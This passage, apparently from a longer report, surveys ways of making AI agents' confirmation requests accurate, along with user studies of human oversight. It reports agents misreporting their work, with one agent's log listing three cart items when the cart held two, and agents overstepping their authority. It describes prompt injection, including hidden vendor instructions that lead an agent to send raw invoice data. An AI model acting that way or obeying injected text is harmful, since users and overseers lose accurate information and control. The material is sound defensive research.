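Rechecking the page before a click helps only if the request the user approved was accurate. In most of the agents described so far, the request's wording comes from the model or the page's own labels, and either can misdescribe the action.

If the model writes the description, it can make a mistake, as with the latte in the coffee study, or repeat a false claim from the page. Copying the page's labels avoids the model's mistakes but lets the site's designer choose the wording, such as "Continue" on a button that places an order. Security researchers have also shown that attackers can manipulate approval prompts so that people misunderstand what they are approving.

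Irshad and colleagues, who designed the Verifiable Action Card, write the problem as a formula. Let θ(a) be the true details of an action a, such as its recipient and amount. An ordinary request σ depends on the page's label ℓ and the model's text m:

σ = f(ℓ, m)

Nothing here depends on θ(a), so the request can look harmless whatever the action does. They want a request that depends on the true details and on the user's typed instruction I:

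σ = g(θ(a), I)

A dishonest page can still change the action, for example by adding a fee to the form, but then the request changes with it.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised the same problem in the 1990s. A digital signature covers the bits of a file, but the signer sees only what a program displays. Cryptographers described the goal as "what you see is what you sign".

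*What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) requires a signing system to display everything the user signs, in a form they can understand. Common document formats make this hard because the file itself determines how it is displayed. A contract can contain white text on a white background, or a small program that shows different content at different times. Scheibelhofer proposes keeping the content in one file and the layout in another. For example, a ministry could define a standard sales contract and certify a layout for it, so that even the person who wrote a contract couldn't influence how it looked to the signer. On a checkout page, the seller controls both the content and the layout.

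Showing the raw data instead doesn't solve the problem. Scheibelhofer points out that most people can't read a file's underlying code, and that even a row of ones and zeros is only one way of displaying it. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the principle "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits. They propose instead that the signer's view and any later reader's view must have the same meaning, even if they look different. A blurry fax of an order would meet this test if it were complete and unambiguous.

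In the train ticket example, the user sees the confirmation request, and the rail company's server later reads the order. If the user approves "One seat on the 9:10" but the server receives an order for a seat and an insurance policy, the description fails the test because it omits the insurance.

### Approvals tied to an amount and a payee

European payment law applies the principle to the amount and the payee. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this "dynamic linking". When a payment provider has to authenticate the payer of an online payment, it must make the payer aware of both details. The resulting approval code is valid only for that amount and payee, and a change to either cancels it. Providers can skip this authentication for some payments, including many of up to €30.

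As with AP2's signed orders, the rail company couldn't raise the total after the user approved it. But the user wouldn't learn that the order includes insurance, because the description "€61 to the rail company" is accurate without mentioning it.

The user also needs to see the two values somewhere the shop's page can't change them. A trusted display is a part of the screen drawn by the browser or operating system that a web page cannot alter. Mozilla's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation* describes one that already exists for payments:

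1. The shop's page asks the browser to confirm a payment and supplies the details.
2. The browser opens its own dialog with the merchant's name, the card or account, and the amount and currency.
3. The user selects "Verify" and proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The browser passes the displayed details directly to the device's authenticator, which signs them. No script on the page can alter them on the way.
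5. The bank checks the signed details.

In June 2023, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, announced that the feature was stable and had received wide review, a stage it calls "Candidate Recommendation".

This would help with the ticket because the payment itself opens the dialog. The user would see the €61 total even if the agent had misunderstood what the button did, which the agent's own request can't guarantee. But the site has to support the feature, and the dialog has no room for a list of items.

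### The five parts of the Verifiable Action Card

The Verifiable Action Card, published in September 2026, extends these ideas to forms on ordinary websites, whether or not the site cooperates. Irshad and colleagues built it into a working browser with an agent that reads the DOM. It has five parts:

1. **Marking page text as untrusted.** Before the model reads anything from a page, including the names of buttons, the software wraps it in a marker that identifies it as data from a possibly hostile site. The model may ignore the marker, so the other parts don't depend on its obedience.
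2. **Reading the form.** Just before an action that might commit the user, the software inspects the target and the form around it. It records the kind of action, the site that will receive the data, the recipient, the amount, any file to upload, and the button's name. To find the recipient and amount, it looks for fields with names such as "to", "payee", "amount" or "total", and for values that are email addresses.
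3. **Showing a card on a trusted display.** The browser draws the card outside the web page, so the page can't restyle it or push part of it out of view. "Deny" is the default and the most prominent button. The card also shows whether the details came from the user's instruction or from the page.
4. **Flagging values the user never mentioned.** The software recognizes a committing action by its structure, such as a click that submits a form by POST, whatever the button's label. It flags the action if the instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked for something like a summary. Unflagged actions get a lighter request that takes one tap.
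5. **Comparing the outgoing values.** As the form leaves the browser, the software makes the comparison described earlier. If the recipient or amount has changed, it cancels the action and shows the card again.

None of this needs an extra call to a model. The software reads the form and applies fixed rules.

### A library payment on the card

In an invented example, a user writes, "Pay €20 to friends@library.example for my membership." The agent opens the library's website and fills in a form with to=friends@library.example, amount=20 and note=membership. The button is named "Continue".

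When the agent tries to click "Continue", the software treats the click as a committing action because the button submits a form by POST, regardless of the button's label. It records library.example as the receiving site, friends@library.example as the recipient, and 20 as the amount. The user's instruction contains the recipient, the amount and the word "pay", so the software doesn't flag anything. The user sees the values and approves with one tap. The software compares the recipient and amount again when the form is sent, finds no difference, and lets the payment through.

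If the user had written "Pay my library membership," the same harmless form would have produced a warning, because the instruction includes neither the recipient nor the amount. The user would then have to know or look up what the membership costs.

The train ticket is harder to handle. If the form contains total=61 and insurance=yes, the software would flag the €61 because the user mentioned only €60. But it would also flag the correct €54 fare once the agent had removed the insurance, because the published rule checks whether the instruction mentions an amount, not whether the amount is within a limit. The card doesn't display the insurance field. And if the form contains only order=8841 because the server holds the rest, the card can't show an amount.

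These are gaps in one version's rules, and a developer could fix some of them. It would be easy to compare a total with a stated limit and to list every field. Working out what order 8841 contains is harder, because the software would have to go back to the visible page.

### The results and the simulated user

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks such as sending a message or making a $20 payment. They ran five models in four conditions, for 293 trials in total. A local server recorded what each form submitted, so an agent couldn't get credit for an action it only claimed to have taken.

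| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Request based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without marking page text as untrusted | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

A confirmation request based on the label was hardly better than no request. Marking page text as untrusted did not affect attack success once the other parts were in place. The card also reduced task completion only slightly, since the agents left about a fifth of tasks unfinished even without any confirmation.

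The 0% needs to be read with more caution because a fixed rule stood in for the user. In the label condition, the rule approved the action unless the label contained one of five words (delete, transfer, wire, withdraw or pay) that was missing from the instruction. In the card condition, it refused every flagged action and approved the rest, so the result doesn't show whether a person would notice a strange recipient or a wrong amount.

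The result therefore shows that the software's own checks caught every attack the agents attempted, but not that a person reading the card would have refused. Irshad and colleagues attribute the gap between 72% and 0% entirely to what the two requests displayed, arguing that the simulated human was the same in both. But the two rules were different, so the gap also reflects a user who obeys every warning.

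The software never wrongly blocked a legitimate task, partly because the researchers built the legitimate pages so that a correctly working flag would not trigger. Under their rule, the user who wrote "Pay my library membership" would have refused the payment.

The test was also small and uneven. Two models account for 248 of the 293 trials, and another for only seven. If the trials were spread evenly over the four conditions, the card was tested against about 40 attacks. With no successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be several percent. The paper is also inconsistent about its scope. It gives 24 scenarios in the description of the method but ten in the discussion of its limits. It reports that the card stopped a payee from changing after approval, yet leaves systematic tests of changing pages to future work.

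The method also needs a page structure that software can read, which canvas interfaces and remote desktops lack. Even on an ordinary page, a rule that looks for a field named "amount" could miss one named "Betrag", the German word for amount.

### Language models as approvers

A second study, *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), tested approvers that had to read the request. It compared descriptions written by an agent with cards that a separate program generated from the agent's function call. The cards listed every argument, showed all recipients in the title, and put the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

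The approvers were 15 language models from nine vendors, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. In one case, the agent's description of an email omitted a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on the description but refused it when they saw the card.

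The models were equally careful in both conditions. When a description omits the second recipient, neither a model nor a careful human reading it would find anything to object to.

The card also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 16%. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that the researchers had put where a real message would be. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. Even so, a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to, and a form's session numbers and tracking codes could also lead a puzzled user to refuse.

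Kodathala and colleagues also simulated a reader who misses some differences at assumed rates. When the card showed only the payee and amount, as payment rules require, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card. An email may be harmful because of its subject, its text or an extra recipient, and a card designed for payments leaves those out.

Showing the card on the user's phone gave no measurable benefit over showing it on a trusted display on the same computer. The tests never included an attack on the computer's display, so the comparison favors the computer.

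No people took part in this study either. Its cards describe function calls, which already contain the details to display. For a click on "Continue", the software has to reconstruct those details from the page, as Irshad and colleagues do.

### Keeping the approved values fixed

An accurate card protects the user only if the software uses the values the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues' system stores the function call when it creates the card and executes that stored copy after the user approves it. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the system rejects them.

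Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could test in agent development kits, three kept the approved arguments fixed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK. One did so only partly, and the other four allowed the arguments to change after approval.

A browser agent usually can't execute a stored copy, because the website's own code assembles the data when the click arrives. The agent has to compare the outgoing data with the approved values instead, as the Verifiable Action Card does. The comparison should ignore formatting differences, such as "54" versus "54.00", but still catch any change in meaning. Software that strips out punctuation before comparing would treat €54.00 and €5,400 as equal.

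### Agents that see only pixels

Some agents work from screenshots alone, so there are no fields from which to build a card. The software can still check whether the agent's account of a click fits the place it is about to click. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, do this with a small program outside the agent that runs two separate checks:

- **The clicked region:** the program cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with example images of restricted and permitted buttons.
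- **The stated reason:** it compares the agent's reasoning with short descriptions of dangerous and safe actions, such as resetting all passwords or saving a document.

In the basic design, the program blocks the click if either check finds a closer match on the dangerous side. The two checks together take about 14 milliseconds on a data-center chip, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to plan.

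Each check catches errors the other misses. In 20 scenarios with plain gray buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the region check missed every dangerous action because the buttons looked the same in safe and dangerous cases. The reason check caught all of them with no false alarms. But it did worse on screenshots from 26 professional programs, where it misjudged about a quarter of the correct clicks.

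For the main test, the researchers took 260 of those screenshots and simulated one correct click and three misclicks on each, which gave 1,040 cases. The best combination let the region check decide and used the stated reason only to add further blocks. It caught 87.4% of the misclicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. Its F1 score was 0.915, compared with 0.889 for the region check alone. (F1 combines the share of wrong clicks that the program caught with the share of its blocks that were justified, and 1 is perfect.)

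Three-quarters of the clicks in that test were wrong, far more than a competent agent would get wrong in normal use. If an agent misclicked 5% of the time, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about seven in ten stops needless.

Liu and colleagues also reproduced 13 desktop scenarios from an existing safety test. The program blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. The researchers judged that only one of the seven was a real mismatch between the agent's intention and the button. In that case, the agent meant to cancel a software update but was about to click "Install Now". The program blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous, and would also have blocked legitimate clicks on them.

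Both checks would probably pass on the ticket page, because "Continue" and the reason "go to the next step" both look harmless. The program also can't check typed text, the recipient of an email or the choice of an attachment. It is better suited to catching a misplaced click than to telling the user what they are about to approve. An application could show the image of the clicked region beside the agent's description so the user can compare them.

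### Chrome's critic that doesn't see the page

Parker describes a check in Chrome that works from even less information. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, reviews each action after the main model chooses it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and sends feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

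The critic doesn't read the page, so text on the page can't mislead it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject.

Without that context, the critic would probably approve a click on a button at the rail company's site, because the click fits the goal of buying a ticket whether or not the insurance box is ticked. It should be better at stopping an action unrelated to the task, such as sending an email in the middle of a booking. The critic described earlier that receives a marked screenshot could detect the ticked box, but a misleading sentence beside the box could also mislead it.

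Parker doesn't list the metadata or give figures for how often the critic is right. The critic can't replace Chrome's confirmation prompts, because it gives the user no description to approve.

### What the model should still write

A card made only of field values can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. Most people can't tell from a bank account number that the money is going to their landlord. Nor can they tell from "insurance=yes" that the site ticked the box in advance or that the ticket is available without it. If the agent chose the 9:40 train because the 9:10 was full, the form will contain the later train but not the reason for it. A description written by a model can include all of this, and it can translate a form that the user can't read.

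The values of a single action can also leave out what happened earlier. Hossain and colleagues point out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user tells an agent not to share their home address, and the agent copies the address into a document, then later proposes to send the document to a hotel. "Send booking.pdf to the hotel" is accurate but omits the fact that the file contains the address. In Hossain and colleagues' design, trusted software tracks where the data came from and combines that history with the user's instruction and the exact pending action. They also want the user to be able to check each claim in the request.

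The best answer to the question of authorship is probably to divide the request by source:

| Part of the request | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving site and submitted values | Software that reads the form and checks the outgoing data | Some values mean nothing to the user, and others exist only on the server |
| Items, prices and conditions | The seller's page, marked as the seller's wording | The seller may describe them misleadingly |
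| The user's limits | The original instruction, word for word | The instruction may be vague |
| Differences from the instruction | Software, where a simple comparison is enough | It can't judge whether a later train is acceptable |
| Purpose, meaning and alternatives | The model, marked as its explanation | The model may be wrong |

For the ticket, a request built this way might read:

> **This form will go to the rail company**
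>
> - Passenger: Anna Berg
> - Train: 9:10
> - Travel insurance: yes (**selected by the site**)
> - Total: €61 (**over your €60 limit**)
>
> *The agent's explanation, which may be wrong:* The site added €7 travel insurance that you didn't ask for. I can remove it and buy the ticket for €54.

The software can produce both warnings without a model if it can read the total from the form or page. Its record of the agent's actions contains no click on the insurance box, and it only has to compare 61 with 60. The model adds an explanation of what the €7 is for and a suggestion for avoiding it.

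Where to put the explanation is less clear. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. With a false explanation on the card, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, so the card protected the approver no better than the agent's description alone. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. But for each of the 15 language models, removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions. Kodathala and colleagues' card hides the explanation until the user opens it. On the ticket request, that would hide the offer to buy for €54, so the application should provide that option as a separate button.

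## Do people notice wrong actions when asked to approve them?

An accurate confirmation request protects users only if they spot the problem and refuse. The tests of confirmation cards couldn't show whether people would do this, because a fixed rule or a language model answered in the user's place. Studies with real participants are not very encouraging. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that a simulated attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

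Those people were trying to finish a job and had not been asked to look for mistakes. Other studies are closer to a confirmation request. Some asked participants to approve or refuse an action before it ran, and others asked them to check finished work. The timing matters for committing actions because once clicking "Continue" has placed the order, a user who notices the insurance can only ask for a refund.

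### Four requests for the same action

The most direct evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. After two practice rounds, each participant made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were legitimate, and the other half broke a restriction the user had set.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct, and the file name looks ordinary.

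The four interfaces presented such a request in different amounts of detail:

- **Short description:** a brief account of the action, as in a conventional approval prompt.
- **Exact arguments:** the description plus the precise details of the function call, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** all of that, plus the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
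- **Linked consequence:** the same facts as the full log, rearranged. The screen quotes the restriction, puts the pending action beside the history, and states their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, the statement explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

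| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In two-thirds of the unsafe cases, the problem lay in how the action related to earlier steps, which the first two interfaces didn't show, so the 55% for the short description doesn't mean that participants were careless. The last two figures are more worrying, because participants who had every relevant fact on the screen still approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests.

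Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Rearranging those facts seems to have helped a little more, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the linked consequence. Those 120 decisions came from only 20 people, so one unusually trusting person could affect six of them. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

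The evidence that the linked version saves time is a bit stronger. Participants decided about five seconds faster than with the log, and the interval for that difference (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero. Participants still found both detailed interfaces much more work than the short description, rating them 43 and 44 on a standard workload scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27.

The linked statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either version. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files.

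More careful participants also refused more legitimate requests. The approval rate for legitimate requests dropped from 91.7% to 85.8%, which matters because nearly all requests in ordinary use are legitimate. If one request in 100 were harmful and these rates held, a person using the linked version would refuse about 14 legitimate requests per 100 and stop the harmful one about three times in four. Real users would probably become less suspicious if they rarely saw a harmful request, so they would refuse fewer legitimate requests and approve more harmful ones.

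These results don't transfer directly to clicks, because the participants judged function calls, which already contain details such as the file and the recipient. For a click on "Continue", a browser agent would first have to collect those details from the page.

The stated consequence would also have to be correct. The statements in the user study always were, but in a separate test without participants, the software that produces them couldn't decide about six of 120 violations and missed another seven, which a user would not be warned about.

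A second experiment suggests that Hossain and colleagues' rates aren't unusual. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approved actions in which an agent overstepped its authority. In a human-in-the-loop condition, participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, or 40.3%. People who had written their own permission rules approved 133 of 199, or 66.8%. But they saw only the actions that their rules required them to review, so the higher figure doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

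### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

The ticked insurance box is a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested first agents, then people, then people supervising an agent.

The agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Four were general-purpose models that controlled a browser through added software. None of the four unticked a data-sharing box that the site had ticked in advance, though two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, mentioned the box in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in its cart and checked out anyway. So an agent that has seen the travel insurance won't necessarily remove it or tell the user.

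The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped at the ticked box to ask the user. Operator did best overall, avoiding 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopping to ask at the other five.

Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people, who didn't know the study was about manipulation. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, watching recordings to avoid delays. Participants could pause the video, which stood in for a confirmation request. They approved Operator's actions by letting the video continue and objected by skipping the task.

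The table gives the results for six of the 16 pages:

| Manipulation | People who avoided it alone | People who avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

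Participants avoided the manipulation more often in supervised tasks on ten pages and less often on two. On the other four, every participant avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, including those four ties. About 11 people saw each page in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

People's vigilance doesn't account for all of the improvement. Operator avoided most of the manipulations without help. Participants also tended to stop a task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This often protected them from a manipulation they hadn't noticed, but it left the task undone.

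The five pages where Operator had stopped to ask are a better test of human judgment, because the agent left the decision to the user. Operator asked at the right moments, but supervising participants avoided the manipulation on those pages only 54% of the time on average. When working alone, participants avoided it an average of 33% of the time. On each of the other 11 pages, at least 90% of supervising participants avoided it.

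Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative after 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked or the one tab it had opened. One accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realized they might be too small.

The screen layout added to the problem. As is common for such agents, it showed Operator's written plan in one panel and the web page in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, for example by assuming that it had picked the cheapest product. They spent effort working out what the agent was doing, which left less for examining the page.

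Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them about it, such as before it placed an order. But they complained that it asked too late, because it had already chosen among several reasonable products without consulting them. One participant wanted to see the top three options before deciding. Another was happy for the agent to fill in personal details but wanted it to pause whenever there was a choice to make.

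A confirmation request at checkout can't show users that the agent passed over a better option, because the alternatives are no longer on the screen. If a user asks for "a morning train", the agent might request approval for the 9:10 at €54 without mentioning a 9:40 at €38. Every detail of the request would be true, and the user would see no reason to refuse.

The recordings limit what the study can show, because participants couldn't scroll up the page or take control. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, avoided this problem by having 48 people supervise agents in a live web environment. They compared four ways of dividing the work between user and agent. Strategies built around a plan reduced how often participants encountered problematic actions, but the choice of strategy had a less clear effect on whether they corrected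 the ones they could see. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgment.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft whose agent shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make errors easier to find by building a clearer display for it. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

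In the first study, participants used the existing display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

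The failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's own description. The participant had added two side dishes, and the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

Magentic-UI also asks for approval before irreversible actions. Four participants wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not only accept or reject the agent's proposal. This supports giving the person buying the ticket a button such as "Remove the insurance and buy for €54".

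The second study tested review after the task. Participants used one of three summaries to judge whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. When the answer was wrong, they recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap.

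People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. That is a poor test for a purchase, because a reasonable process can still end in the wrong order. For example, an agent could report "I found the 9:10, entered your details and went to the checkout" when the order includes insurance the user didn't want.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

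| Measure | Original display | New interface | Standardized difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

A standardized difference of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that measure, the new interface made people noticeably faster at finding errors and much more confident about the errors they missed. Both estimates rest on little data and have wide intervals. The evidence is slightly stronger for the increase in confidence than for the increase in speed, whose interval includes zero.

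The new interface raised accuracy slightly, but it was no better than the original at helping participants catch wrong answers. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one.

The interface's green check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a check mark.

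### Faulty work that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when nothing on the screen suggests a problem. Its 36 participants reviewed finished programs written by a coding agent rather than clicks on a website. But the situation resembles the ticket page, where the button works, the form is valid and the insurance causes no error message.

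Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed the fault out. In the last two, it had a silent fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing the code over, they could read and change it, run it with their own examples, and question the agent.

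Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check. In 40, they looked into a risk that was relevant to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They recognized the fault in 30 of those 35 cases. In the other five, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

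One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge would have revealed the error. A participant had to try a case such as a €20 charge followed by a €20 refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Similarly, someone approving a ticket purchase could carefully check the passenger's name, the date and the departure time without looking at the insurance.

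Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data. Neither device reliably showed when someone was about to miss a fault. The gaze differences between successful and unsuccessful reviews mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's own reviews with one another. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish the two. An application therefore couldn't use these signals to tell whether a user had examined a request.

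Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the code, so the result doesn't prove that slower reviewers notice more. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed a fault and 43% when they missed one, which suggests they were reading or thinking.

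Programming skill seemed to help, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for purchases, someone who often books trains might be better at spotting unwanted insurance than someone who often uses agents.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had six people, so this evidence is weak. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success with silent faults rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but chose better checks. Practice may also have contributed.

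### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

The share of wrong cases that people missed varies widely between these studies, partly because each research team decided how hard the errors would be to find:

| Study | When people judged | What they judged | Wrong cases accepted or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Before the action | Function calls | 24% to 55%, depending on the interface |
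| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Before the action | Overreaching actions in permission prompts | 40% with a human in the loop |
| Tang and colleagues | During a recording | Manipulative websites | 0% to 75%, depending on the page |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | After the task | Answers to questions | 46% with either interface |
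| Dissanayake and colleagues | After the agent wrote the code, with a chance to fix it | Short programs | 61% |

Only the first two studies let people prevent an action by refusing it, as a confirmation request does. Hossain and colleagues' design is good for comparing interfaces, since each group faced the same mix of requests. It is less suited to predicting how often people approve harmful actions in daily life, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. Tang and colleagues' study is more useful for learning where people look while an agent works.

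People who review finished work have an advantage over people who approve a click, because they can inspect the result, for example by opening the cart or running the program. Someone approving "Continue" has to rely on a prediction of what it will do, but has only one action to check, while a reviewer may face a long record of steps. Error rates from later review could therefore overestimate or underestimate the error rates for approvals.

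In both situations, people tended to judge what the display showed and accept it if it looked reasonable. They missed what the display left out or made hard to find, such as the origin of the auditor's file or the products in tabs that Operator hadn't opened. Asking users to "check carefully" is unlikely to solve this, since many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did check but looked in the wrong place.

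The studies found different effects on people's confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the linked consequence had slightly more realistic confidence in their decisions than people who saw the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved interface made people more confident in wrong answers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the linked statements were always true, while the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes.

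Hossain and colleagues suggest testing approval with deliberately wrong statements to see whether people catch them. Until someone runs that test, confirmation requests should include little reassurance. A green check mark beside "Matches your request" is risky if it reflects only the model's own assessment, because it could lead the user to stop checking when the model is wrong.

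## How often should an agent ask?

People approve many wrong actions even when a request contains every relevant fact, so an agent can't make up for weak requests by sending more of them. Each request takes time, and a user who has just approved fifty harmless clicks may not read the next one. The agent needs a way to decide which actions are worth asking about.

### The price of a question

Let *c* be the time it takes to answer a request, *p* the chance that the pending action is wrong, *q* the chance that the user notices when asked, and *R* the cost of repairing the mistake afterwards. Asking pays if

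p × q × R > c

The left side is the repair cost that the question can be expected to save. (The formula leaves out the cost of users refusing correct actions, which makes every question a little more expensive.)

In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, quick requests took participants who had written their own permission rules about 9 seconds each (3,414.6 seconds for 381 requests).

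Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, assume that a shopping agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time and needs 20 seconds to redo one. If the agent adds an item to the cart without asking, the expected repair time is 0.125 × 20 = 2.5 seconds, so a 9-second question would take longer than it saves. Even if users caught every mistake, asking would save time only if the agent were wrong more than 45% of the time.

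If a user values their time at €20 an hour, wrongly buying a nonrefundable €54 ticket loses them the equivalent of 2.7 hours, or 9,720 seconds. A detailed request takes about 33 seconds to answer, and people caught about 76% of unsafe requests with the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a wrong purchase is above 33 ÷ (0.76 × 9,720) = 0.45%, or about one purchase in 220, which is true of most agents.

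If the user could cancel the ticket for a full refund with five minutes' work, the threshold would rise to about 14%. The button and the price are the same in both cases, so a rule such as "always ask before purchases" is cruder than the calculation. But the rule is much easier to apply, because the agent doesn't need to estimate *p*, and models are poor at predicting what a click will do. The harm from some mistakes, such as sending a private message to the wrong person, also can't be measured in seconds.

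### When one mistake spoils the next steps

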